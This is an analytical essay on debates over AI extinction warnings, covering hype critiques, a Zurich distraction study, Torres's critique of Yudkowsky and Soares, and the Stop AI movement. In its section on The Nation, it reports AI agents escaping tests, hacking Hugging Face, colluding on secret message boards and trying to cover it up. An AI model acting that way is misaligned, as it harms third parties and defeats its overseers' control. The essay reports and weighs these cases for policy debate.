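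The introduction to Thiel supports Altman's remark, but it is less certain that the warnings did the damage. Yudkowsky began his career trying to build AGI, and he promised readers wonders while warning them of disasters. Someone like Brockman could have believed the promises and ignored the warnings. The remark is also weak evidence of the effect warnings have now. Around 2010 one persuasive writer could introduce a few rich people to a new idea, but investors in 2026 already know that AI might be important.

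Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer with long-standing ties to the rationalist community, made a similar charge in a 2025 essay for Palladium magazine. Besides DeepMind's early funding, he pointed to the $30 million that Open Philanthropy directed to OpenAI in 2017. His criticism is harsher than Altman's because he thinks the mistake is about to happen again, with governments in place of investors. He argued that if campaigners convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, the government will develop it for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt.

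Unlike most of the hype argument, this applies more to halt advocates than to executives. A minister can accept a campaigner's description of superintelligence and still reject the advice to stop building it. MIRI's answer is its proposed treaty, which the United States and China would have to join together so that neither had to fear the other's military programme. But campaigners have to convince each government of the danger before there is a treaty, and Landau-Taylor worries about what happens between those two points.

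The evidence since his essay is mixed. Sanders and Ansari reached the conclusion halt advocates hoped for. Yet Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, a report on Gebru's interview with CNN, describes growing pressure in the United States to treat AI as a strategic resource in competition with China. Gebru objected in the interview that a national-security framing takes decisions about AI out of public debate. She and Landau-Taylor agree on little else, but both fear a government that takes talk of superintelligence seriously and wants to have it.

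Warnings of extinction attract people as well as money, and some of those people go to safety organisations instead of the companies. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a New York Times report, describes Mike Winer, who left a promising career in physics in 2024 because he was afraid of AI. He joined the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with eight employees that looks for mathematical ways to predict what an AI system will do. According to The Nation, two researchers announced in September 2026 that they were leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR, a safety organisation. Nobody has counted how many people the warnings send in each direction, but more may go to the companies, which have far more jobs to offer.

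The same report says that some people in the safety movement are putting off having children or have stopped saving for a pension. They are clearly not trying to sell AI, though companies might still use their warnings to do so.

### Who gets the blame?

According to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026), Gebru argues that people remain responsible for AI, just as people ask who built a bridge when it falls down. Talk of an AI with its own aims makes it easier to forget the builders. Dekeyser applied this argument to the "rogue" agents that broke out of companies' tests during the summer, and said that the company itself had created the conditions in which an agent goes rogue.

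Theresa Züger, who leads research on AI and society at a Berlin institute, extends the argument to talk about the speed of AI development. In taz's *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger*, she says that when executives call the pace of development the main problem, they make AI sound like a force of nature rolling over everyone. She sees the same effect in claims that humanity is in danger and in suggestions that competition forces companies to continue to the point of destruction. She says such talk makes people feel powerless, which suits the industry, when in fact somebody decided to accept each of the risks.

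The policies the executives ask for give her some support. Züger says outside supervision works only if it is independent and based in law, whereas Amodei would like companies to choose who inspects them and how. The Nation likewise found that most of the remedies in his essay were voluntary. Gebru calls the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. She says the companies are lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

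It would be strange to accuse MIRI or Stop AI of this. MIRI wants inspectors to approve training runs, and Stop AI wants governments to disband the companies. Coxon's post named two employers and accused them of gambling with people's lives. All three think AI might act on its own, but they also hold particular companies responsible for building it.

Still, some halt advocates do describe AI companies as forced to continue, which is the kind of language Züger objects to. Coxon added that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are trapped in a race to be first. Stop the AI Race makes the same assumption when it asks for a pause on the condition that every other laboratory pauses too. The demand is practical, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to the others. But it also lets Amodei say that he would stop if he could, and Züger would answer that no law prevents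 him from being more careful now.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

The oldest complaint is that people have only so much attention, and warnings of extinction take up too much of it. Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that if we build regulations around "a future fantasy" we "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us". According to an essay in Undark, this might suit the industry because calling attention to a hypothetical threat takes much less sacrifice from a company than dealing with the harm and costs its products are already causing.

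Undark's explanation applies only to people who profit from AI, and its author aims it at them. A halt would require more sacrifice from the companies than almost any rule about bias or copyright. But a warning could be a distraction no matter who gives it. A voter could stop caring about biased software after reading about extinction, whether the article quoted Altman or PauseAI.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make readers care less about AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers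 then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. A large drop in concern about present harms would have been hard to miss in a sample this size. Hoes cautiously concluded in the University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

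This is good evidence against the claim about individual readers, and the critics should stop making that version. But Stilgoe worries about regulators, and the experiments did not include any. Legislative committees have limited hearings and newspapers have one front page, so warnings of extinction could crowd out other issues there even if individual readers can worry about many things at once. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of hearing about extinction every week for three years.

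*Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, a 2026 study, is about a different question, whether worry leads to action. Reletter's *AI PANIC* page lists a post about it by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who is hostile to the safety movement. In her headline, she says that doomsday warnings neither concern nor mobilise the public, and she writes that years of talk about human extinction failed to resonate. The warnings did raise concern in the Zurich experiments, which is hard to reconcile with her first claim. Her claim about mobilisation may still be right, since people can worry without writing to their representative. Her post came out before the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation, so public reactions may have changed since.

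If Weiss-Blatt is right that the warnings leave the public unmoved, that is a problem for the critics as well as for PauseAI, because the warnings are then unlikely to be drawing many people away from campaigns about bias and exploited workers. They may still impress investors or take up legislators' time, which her finding about mobilisation doesn't cover.

The evidence about legislators is limited to individual cases. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share out its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim called safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, because environmental and labour groups have more supporters and bigger lobbies. When Ocasio-Cortez presented the bill,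 she used "existential" to describe immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs, and did not mention extinction.

In this case, present harms were taking attention away from extinction. But this is a single bill with almost no chance of passing, and Transformer's account comes from the safety side. ControlAI is a better example for the critics, because it campaigns only on extinction and has held hundreds of meetings with lawmakers. A researcher could use those lawmakers' speeches and questions to find out whether they then spent less time on other harms.

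### The Nation's reply

The Nation's article challenges the critics from their own political side. It says that AI companies had a "cockroach summer", because each reported incident suggested there were more. In July OpenAI reported that some of its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and hacked the website Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed four hacks by its agents, and Meta disclosed one. A later investigation found that around 1,200 agents had been involved in the Hugging Face attack and had set up secret message boards where they planned it and tried to cover it up.

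A writer in The Nation expected progressive critics to seize on all this, but many dismissed it as marketing. When someone asked Gebru to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she hadn't spent decades in research to talk about "the Cookie Monster not being real". The writer also couldn't see how a man who insults his employer as he leaves could be doing its marketing.

That rules out the theory that Coxon's resignation was a stunt, but Dekeyser's point still stands, since Coxon could make Anthropic look powerful without meaning to. The incidents themselves are more of a problem for the critics. By September, AI agents were breaking into other people's computers, a present harm with identifiable victims. Outside investigators had uncovered much of this, so it was probably not a publicity campaign by the companies.

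The Nation adds that if warnings of doom are a marketing ploy, they are failing with the public. It cites Pew Research Center polling in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Pew had already found 52% in 2023, so the summer's revelations can't explain the rise. A company raising billions from a few large investors may also care little about public opinion.

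Gebru could accept every fact in The Nation's article without believing in superintelligence. A company that loses control of its software in a test and damages someone else's website has made a faulty product, and she already says that companies should be held responsible for faulty products under existing law. The Nation reaches a similar conclusion, that the engineers aren't remotely competent to handle the safety problems they have created. They disagree mostly about whether the public should be afraid. The Nation has the stronger argument on this point, because dismissing the attack as a Cookie Monster story makes it harder to hold OpenAI responsible.

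The evidence for each part of the publicity argument depends on who is giving the warning:

| Claimed effect of the warnings | Executives who keep building | People who want the companies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI look powerful | Plausible, but nobody has measured it among buyers or investors | Plausible as a side effect, and some legislators respond by seeking a ban |
| Bring in money and recruits | Supported for the early laboratories, untested for current investment | Supported for Yudkowsky's early influence, though his promises may have mattered more than his warnings |
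| Move blame to machines | Partly supported by their preference for voluntary rules | Mostly contradicted by their demands, except when they describe companies as trapped |
| Reduce concern about present harms | Contradicted for readers of headlines, untested for legislators and the press | The same, since the experiments tested the message and not the speaker |

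## Are Yudkowsky and Soares against superintelligence, or only against building it now?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their New York Times bestseller *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) that the world must stop the race to superintelligence. Torres charges that they still hope somebody will build it one day. In a Truthdig review, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres concludes that they are not "opposed to building ASI" and do not care whether our species goes extinct.

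Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that work on superintelligence should stop, but disagrees about why it should stop and what people may do afterwards. This makes Yudkowsky and Soares the hardest halt advocates to classify as either allies or members of the AGI project.

### What the authors ask for

According to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that building superintelligence with current techniques would almost certainly lead to human extinction, and that AI companies are therefore in a "suicide race", not an arms race. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares described today's AI systems as "grown not crafted", meaning engineers train them without designing their inner workings, which makes them hard to predict or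 control. He also argued that people can learn from early failures with most technologies, but would get no second try with superintelligence because the first serious failure could kill everyone. He called for an international ban on research towards it.

MIRI's draft treaty would enforce such a ban by limiting training runs and monitoring AI chips. MIRI (2024) had stated the aim behind the treaty earlier, in its January mission and strategy update. It wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's understanding of such systems had "drastically changed" and people had a way to keep the systems from malicious or careless users. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

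Yudkowsky and Soares propose a conditional halt with no end date. Scott Alexander, reviewing their book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, also understood the proposal as a ban on all AI capabilities research now, with a restart only in some distant future when things look more promising.

The severity of Yudkowsky and Soares's demand depends on how they picture the danger. *More Was Possible*, a critical review in Asterisk, says they expect a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that can improve its own code until the amount of hardware it has hardly matters. Someone who expected many AI systems to keep one another in check would have less reason to track everyone's chips. Torres, by contrast, accepts much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the danger but objects to the future they hope for.

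### Torres's argument

Torres expects most readers to take the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. In Torres's view, Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence in the near future. Torres distinguishes capabilities research, which tries to build superintelligence, from safety research, which tries to make sure that its builders can control it. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares want safety research to get ahead of capabilities research. They could then build a superintelligence that would bring immortality, uploaded minds and the colonisation of space, and Torres says they want it as quickly as possible.

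Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of concealing this hope, saying they avoid any mention of it for 230 pages. They tell readers that "Humanity could still decide not to build it", which sounds like a case for never building it, although they would regard that outcome as a catastrophe too.

Torres's remaining premise is that our species would not survive the future Yudkowsky and Soares want. Torres expects posthumans, most of them digital, to take over. Our species would lose its power and then disappear, because it would only use up resources that its successors could put to grander purposes. On this argument, superintelligence would end our species whether or not it could be controlled.

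If the first two premises are true, Yudkowsky and Soares are less than frank about a technology they hope to see one day. Only the last premise would support Torres's claim that they are "no friends of humanity".

### Terminal and final extinction

Torres uses a distinction from academic work on extinction to explain how Yudkowsky and Soares could be campaigning against the thing they want, as the last premise seems to imply. Terminal extinction happens when our species dies out. Final extinction happens when our species dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Final extinction therefore always includes terminal extinction, but terminal extinction can happen without it.

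| What happens | Terminal extinction | Final extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence kills everyone, and there are no posthumans | Yes | Yes |
| Everybody becomes posthuman or has only posthuman children | Yes | No |
| Some people become posthuman and others stay as they are | No | No |
| Nobody builds superintelligence and our species carries on | No | No |

Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, in which our species dies out and leaves no successors. If that is right, they would dread that outcome but welcome one in which our posthuman descendants replace us, while someone who values our species for its own sake would oppose both. If "humanity" includes those descendants, then being replaced by them doesn't count as human extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares can promise to prevent human extinction without promising that *Homo sapiens* will survive.

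Torres quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that humanity should not "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak". The quote fits this reading well, because they would not need the word "bleak" if they objected to any replacement.

But the distinction doesn't account for how a species ends. The second row could describe machines that copy a few minds and kill everyone else, or people who choose, one at a time over several centuries, to change their bodies. Torres says that the outcome is the same whether or not anyone can control superintelligence. That may be true for the species, but it matters enormously to the people alive at the time whether they are killed, and most readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presumably fear dying.

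Torres would answer that the choice would not stay free for long, because people who remained as they are would be weaker than their posthuman neighbours and depend on their goodwill. This fear is reasonable and has some historical support. But it is also a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and Torres's conclusion follows only if the third row, in which both kinds live side by side, is unstable. Torres says only that the utopia would "almost certainly" end our species.

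### Do they want superintelligence later?

Torres's main evidence for the first premise is a footnote in MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024. In it, MIRI wrote that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic" and would waste a great deal of potential, and that it wanted humanity to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely" (MIRI 2024). Torres quotes the footnote accurately. It is attached to the heading "The Objective: Shut it Down", above a passage in which MIRI says it wants to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Readers of that demand could therefore see from the footnote that it was conditional.

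Torres is right that MIRI hopes for superintelligence eventually. The January update contains a similar footnote, in which MIRI says it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence and cites an essay by Soares whose title begins "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future". At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) asked for an international effort to "suspend" frontier research, a word that implies a possible restart. In May 2026 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer and control might bring abundance and flourishing on a scale impossible without it.

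Torres is wrong that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as quickly as possible, though that would have been a fair description of MIRI in 2000. MIRI wrote in its January update that Yudkowsky and his co-founders started it to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed that greater intelligence brought greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem.

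According to another footnote in that update, which Torres does not mention, Yudkowsky and Soares believed by 2024 that people at their present level of intelligence should not even attempt to align a superintelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and then let the smarter people work on alignment. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, and only one researcher expected it to take as long as 52. Nobody knows how to upload a human mind, so waiting for enhancement could easily delay superintelligence until decades after their colleagues expected it. Yudkowsky and Soares do want superintelligence eventually, but "as soon as possible" is a poor summary of their position.

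This footnote also supports Torres's case in a different way, because the critics trace the AGI project back to eugenics, and in it two of the project's most famous opponents propose making people cleverer as a first step. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant calls human genetic engineering "the solution to the alignment problem" and, to show what is possible, says breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. Yudkowsky did not write this, and others in the discussion objected. One doubted that a person with an IQ of 200 could control a machine with an IQ of 2,000. Still, a historian of eugenics would understandably not be reassured by a plan to delay superintelligence while enhancing people.

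Even if MIRI's ban succeeded completely, Torres would still object to uploading or heavily enhancing people while it was in force. Those people would be posthumans, and under this plan they would exist before superintelligence.

Torres also means something slightly different by safety than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Torres writes about a "controllable" superintelligence, as though the goal were to keep it obedient. But as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out, nobody would need to control a machine whose motives matched ours. This doesn't help Yudkowsky and Soares if a machine that keeps rewriting itself would also rewrite its motives. Torres gives a similar reason for thinking that no superintelligence could ever be safe.

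### Did they hide it?

Torres found the evidence for the first premise on MIRI's website, where anyone could read it. The charge is really that Yudkowsky and Soares left their hopes out of the book, the one thing most of the public would read.

More than a year before the book appeared, MIRI announced in its communications strategy that it planned "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for the "nuance and complexity" it would have to keep out of the book. So Yudkowsky and Soares simplified on purpose, and they also published an online supplement for readers who wanted more.

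Yudkowsky and Soares did little to hide the possibility of building superintelligence later. Their book's central claim is about current techniques, and Torres quotes them as writing that the alignment problem "is possible to solve in principle". A careful reader could infer that better techniques might change their answer.

Omitting posthumans is more serious. A reader may support a ban because she wants people like her grandchildren to go on existing. If the campaigners' "humanity" includes digital minds that replace her grandchildren's descendants, she would want to know before signing anything.

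Most campaigns could reasonably leave out their hopes for the distant future. Someone who asks for a ban on a pesticide need not explain what the countryside should look like in a thousand years. The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't depend on such hopes either, since a person who wants digital immortality and a person who wants grandchildren would both lose what they hope for. But MIRI holds itself to a higher standard. In the same strategy, it complains that other organisations give the public a "watered-down version" of what they believe, and it promises "the full unvarnished message". By that standard, the book should have had at least a page on posthumans.

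MIRI also varies in how openly it describes its past. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) says that from 2000 to about 2022 it mainly did research on building smarter-than-human AI "without catastrophic outcomes". This omits the early years, when it was simply trying to speed up the development of such AI.

Still, Torres's description of the book as "propaganda" for a posthuman utopia is hard to square with how enthusiasts for that utopia reacted. The Mindplex writer, who wants superintelligence built, treats Yudkowsky and Soares as opponents. Part of the book's online supplement deals with the opposite complaint, evidently held by some readers, that the two are too attached to human beings. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes people who would welcome machine successors. One is Google's co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly told Elon Musk that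 many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win.

Torres also mentions that MIRI does not match its employees' pension contributions, and treats this as a sign of how serious Yudkowsky and Soares are. If they were only pretending to expect a disaster, MIRI would probably match the contributions.

### What Yudkowsky has said about posthumans

Torres bases the claim that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the end of our species on three conversations that included Yudkowsky but not Soares. Torres writes about "the authors" throughout, but the evidence about Soares is thinner, consisting of his essay, MIRI's footnotes and his wish for enhanced people to work on alignment. This evidence shows that he is a transhumanist, but not that he would be content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear.

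The *Full Transcript* of a February 2023 question-and-answer session with Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, records a host asking Yudkowsky to imagine that in a hundred years humanity was still alive and coexisting with a superintelligent AI, and to explain how that might have happened. Yudkowsky rejected the word "coexistence". He predicted that someone would have solved alignment, and that if there were any humans, the superintelligences would be "quite nice to them".

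He then wondered aloud whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once parents could have enhanced ones. He thought a living person should perhaps be free to choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. But he compared deliberately having an unenhanced child to deliberately having a disabled one, in cruder language that Torres rightly calls offensive. The accusation of eugenics fits this remark well, because he treated being an ordinary human as a defect that parents might have a duty to avoid.

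Torres puts the most emphasis on a passage where Yudkowsky describes a happy future of "beings of light" living in a computing network powered by the Sun, and says that maybe people would have enough sentiment to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. He seems to be imagining an evacuation, or a population that already lives elsewhere, though the quote on its own sounds like a plan for getting rid of us. Just before it in the transcript, he says that superintelligences would be kind to any surviving humans, and in his scenario people would move out because of their own affection for the planet. Even so, hardly anyone in the future he describes would resemble us.

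Torres cuts two remarks that somewhat qualify Yudkowsky's statement. Before mentioning the "beings of light", Yudkowsky says that he has friends who disagree with him "so much about this point". And after saying that this future was always the point for everyone who had been in the field for a long time, he corrects himself: "Maybe not literally everyone, but like, the whole old crew." Torres instead tells readers that everyone in the AI safety camp has always fought for this. The full remarks still count against the movement's founders, but they don't apply to someone who joined PauseAI last year.

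The second conversation was with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram in late 2024. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* describes them discussing whether advanced AI threatens our existence, with Yudkowsky insisting that it does and Wolfram doubting it. A listener writes in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* that Yudkowsky spent three hours trying to give Wolfram an intuition for the danger. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he did not mind a better organism replacing him, and then adding, "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He is afraid of a successor with nothing worthwhile about it. Even in an argument about danger, the remark shows that he does not object to replacement as such.

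The last conversation was with Daniel Faggella, whom Torres calls an outright extinctionist. Faggella hosts a podcast on what should come after humanity and what would make a "worthy successor". The conversation is probably The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, released on 24 January 2025 in a series on governing AGI. Yudkowsky considered a case in which sacrificing all of humanity was the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed their existence. "I would ultimately make that trade-off," he said. He insisted that we do not actually face that trade-off, which Torres also reports.

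A hypothetical answer like this is good evidence of what someone values most, but not of what they plan to do. Yudkowsky ranks a universe of happy minds above the survival of our species if he can't have both. Torres goes further and says that Yudkowsky doesn't care about our species at all. The quotation contradicts this, because Yudkowsky calls losing our species a sacrifice and would accept it only if there were no other way.

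The answer could still matter in practice if researchers learned how to build a superintelligence that would certainly be happy and kind to others like it, but could not guarantee that it would spare us. Yudkowsky's reply to Faggella suggests that he might at least be tempted to build it if no safer route existed, though most people who bought his book would not be.

### How two supporters of a ban would vote

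Suppose one voter, Anna, wants superintelligence banned until somebody proves that it is safe, however long that takes, and another, Ben, wants it banned permanently. Anna's position is close to MIRI's, and Ben's is close to Torres's. If a ban were due to expire after fifty years with no proof of safety, MIRI would oppose the expiry as firmly as Ben would.

| Proposal | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
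| Ban the development of superintelligence, with no end date | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor large stocks of AI chips | Yes | Yes |
| Spend public money on alignment research during the ban | Yes | No, because success would bring the end of the ban closer |
| Let a scientific panel lift the ban once it is satisfied | Yes | No |
| Exempt research on uploading human minds | Yes, if she agrees with MIRI | No, if he agrees with Torres |

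Anna and Ben would vote the same way on whether to have a ban and how to enforce it. But the issues in the table's lower rows would divide them as soon as a legislature started drafting the law, perhaps decades before anybody announces a proof. Anna wants the ban to buy time for research, and Ben sees little point in funding that research.

Ben might still do well to support Anna's bill. A later parliament can repeal even a permanent ban, so how long the ban lasts depends on how many people keep supporting it. Suppose, for illustration, that a permanent ban had a 2% chance of being repealed each year. It would have about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. Anna's ban might attract people who like technology and would never vote for Ben's. If their support cut the yearly chance of Anna's ban ending, by repeal or by proof, to 1%, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years.

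The fourth row is harder for MIRI than it looks, because MIRI concedes in its January update that regulators may have difficulty telling when it is safe to go ahead. This is one reason it prefers brain emulation and human enhancement, where it thinks success would be easier to recognise.

In the review, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone by default, perhaps as carelessly as we destroy ant colonies when we build a road. Torres also agrees that efforts to build one should halt, but wants a permanent ban rather than a pause to "buy time" for safety research. These are large concessions from a critic of the AI safety movement. There is much less common ground with Gebru, who compared a rogue-AI story to the Cookie Monster.

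The second row is less certain, because Torres doesn't think that anyone is close to building superintelligence. MIRI's leaders think that it could come soon and kill everyone, so they are willing to let governments attack a secret data centre as a last resort. Torres objects that this would risk a nuclear war that could kill billions of people. The further off someone thinks superintelligence is, the harder that risk is to justify, so Torres could vote for MIRI's ban but oppose the means of enforcing it.

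## Why did Torres back Stop AI?

In a Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book published on 17 October, Torres (2025) called for a permanent ban on all efforts to build superintelligence and named Stop AI as a group already campaigning for one. According to Transformer, Torres also appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast, posted a photo in a "Stop AI" T-shirt and, until shortly before November 2025, had its supporters' stop-sign emoji next to Torres's name on X.

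Torres's support for Stop AI is the clearest alliance between a TESCREAL critic and a campaign to halt AGI, but it soon became awkward. Five weeks after the review, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside because of an alleged threat from a man linked to Stop AI.

### A split over breaking the law

Before Stop AI existed, Sam Kirchner ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name "No AGI". He and PauseAI US protested together outside OpenAI in February 2024. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter then wanted to take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to the company's doors, and PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI's account of the split doesn't mention posthumans, longtermism or anything else Torres dislikes about the safety movement.

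Stop AI plans to win through civil disobedience. Its proposal cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which the group takes to show that peaceful movements usually bring down tyrannical governments once 3.5% of the population takes part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that about 20 members came to the group's press conference at San Francisco's City Hall that year, and that no other news outlet attended.

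Stop AI also proposes a new federal agency whose members must believe that controlling AGI is impossible. Under FLI's 2025 statement, a prohibition could end if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe. Stop AI would exclude anyone who might reach that conclusion from the agency, making its ban more firmly permanent than one that only lacks an end date.

Stop AI has attacked people in the safety movement as well as the companies. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Two months later a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, and the group has criticised Yudkowsky on social media even though he also wants the race stopped. Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up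 Call For Doomer Rhetoric* that Stop AI's account called Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer". Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for the wish to let posthumans replace us. Stop AI may have meant only that Habryka's work would get people killed, but it was still attacking some of the same people Torres opposes.

### Can a machine stay safe for ever?

Torres's first reason for a permanent ban comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Torres quotes in Truthdig. Unlike ordinary software, a superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting its own code after engineers had tested it, so its makers would need what Yampolskiy calls a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that each new version was as safe as the last. He thinks building one is as hopeless as building a perpetual motion machine. Torres agrees, and concludes that annihilation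 is inevitable if anyone builds superintelligence.

The argument is appealing because any fixed risk, however small, leads to disaster if the system takes it often enough. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of making the system dangerous, the system has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 rewrites safely and about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000.

But the risk might not stay fixed. If the first rewrite had a 1% chance of going wrong and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2%, even over infinitely many rewrites. More generally, let pₙ be the chance that rewrite n goes wrong, given that all earlier ones went right. The chance of never failing is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)⋯, which is above zero as long as no single rewrite is certain to fail and the risks add up to a finite number. If they add up to infinity, the system will fail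 eventually.

So Torres needs to show that the risks would not shrink fast enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the alignment problem is solvable in principle. If somebody did solve it, the risks might shrink, because a machine that already cared about people would want its next version to care about them too, and would check its own rewrites to make sure. Similarly, a parent who loves her children would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to them. But this argument assumes that the machine starts with the right motives and can understand a successor that may be cleverer than it is. If its successors become harder to check, the risks could grow.

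The comparison with perpetual motion also assumes too much. Physicists rule out such machines because energy is conserved, but no known law implies that a program must become dangerous if it keeps rewriting itself. The closest result in computer science is Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers can write a program that they know how to check, and they have proved that a small operating-system kernel called seL4 meets its specification.

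However, nobody has a specification for "never harms humanity". Gebru and Torres make a similar point in their case for well-scoped systems. This argument is better than the one from perpetual motion because it depends only on the claim that nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence is safe. "Possible in principle" is a weak reply to that claim. Even Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans at their present level of intelligence shouldn't try to align a superintelligence.

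Stop AI's argument is more modest than Torres's. Its proposal says that nobody should build AGI because no experiment could prove that it will stay safe forever. That standard would rule out almost every technology, but AGI is one of the few that could kill everyone if it failed.

Torres would still want the ban if somebody found a proof, because the second reason in the review is that a superintelligence under perfect control would serve a future in which posthumans replace us. Someone who cares only about safety would not have this reason to keep the ban.

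### A ban on something distant

Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building superintelligence, which makes banning it look like an odd priority. Torres supports a ban partly because of how much the race to build it costs. Torres cites an estimate that the race would use up about $1.5 trillion in 2025 alone, and suggests that the money could have gone to restoring ecosystems, ending poverty and providing free health care. The figure must include a lot of ordinary spending on AI, but the race can waste money and do damage even if nobody reaches superintelligence.

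This makes the breadth of Stop AI's proposal an advantage. If superintelligence is a long way off, as Torres thinks, a law that bans only superintelligence will change little for years. Stop AI's proposal would take effect at once, because it would require destroying existing general-purpose models and outlaw several uses of AI that already hurt people.

Stop AI itself thinks AGI may be very near. It quotes forecasts from company leaders and argues in its proposal that if five years pass without AGI, "then that is fine", whereas preparing too late could kill everyone. Torres could accept this reasoning without accepting the forecasts. But the reasoning doesn't account for the effect on people of spending those five years believing that they are about to die.

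In the review, Torres found it easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of the AI race. Less than a year later, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios calls him the first prominent American politician to ask for an outright ban.

### Why Stop AI and not PauseAI?

Stop AI marched behind a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", and Kirchner said in an interview that extinction was the group's primary concern, so Torres cannot have chosen it for avoiding talk of extinction. Torres makes a similar prediction, so predicting extinction is not enough by itself to make someone an opponent in Torres's view. The two protest groups differ more in other respects.

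| | Stop AI | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A permanent ban on AGI | A pause until AI is safe and under democratic control |
| Methods | Civil disobedience, including blockades | Legal protest and lobbying |
| View of technology | Human thought should always stay at the forefront of intelligence | Most members consider themselves "techno-optimists" |
| Ties to the safety movement | Calls AI safety "an illusion" and insults leading figures | FLI is its largest single funder, and some of its local leaders came from the movement |

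PauseAI's FAQ explains the term "techno-optimists" by saying that many members love gadgets or help to develop AI, and were excited about what AI might do for humanity. Many found it sad and difficult to realise that AI might be an existential risk. A TESCREAL critic could see this as the same regret expressed in MIRI's footnotes, felt by people who want AI to turn out well and are only afraid that it will turn out badly.

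It would be unfair to call people TESCREALists just because they like technology. Torres's 2026 test is whether someone thinks we ought to create a posthuman species, and a person can enjoy new phones and hope for a cure for cancer without believing that. From Torres's point of view, PauseAI's demand for a pause is better evidence against the group than a liking for technology, because the pause could end with somebody building AGI.

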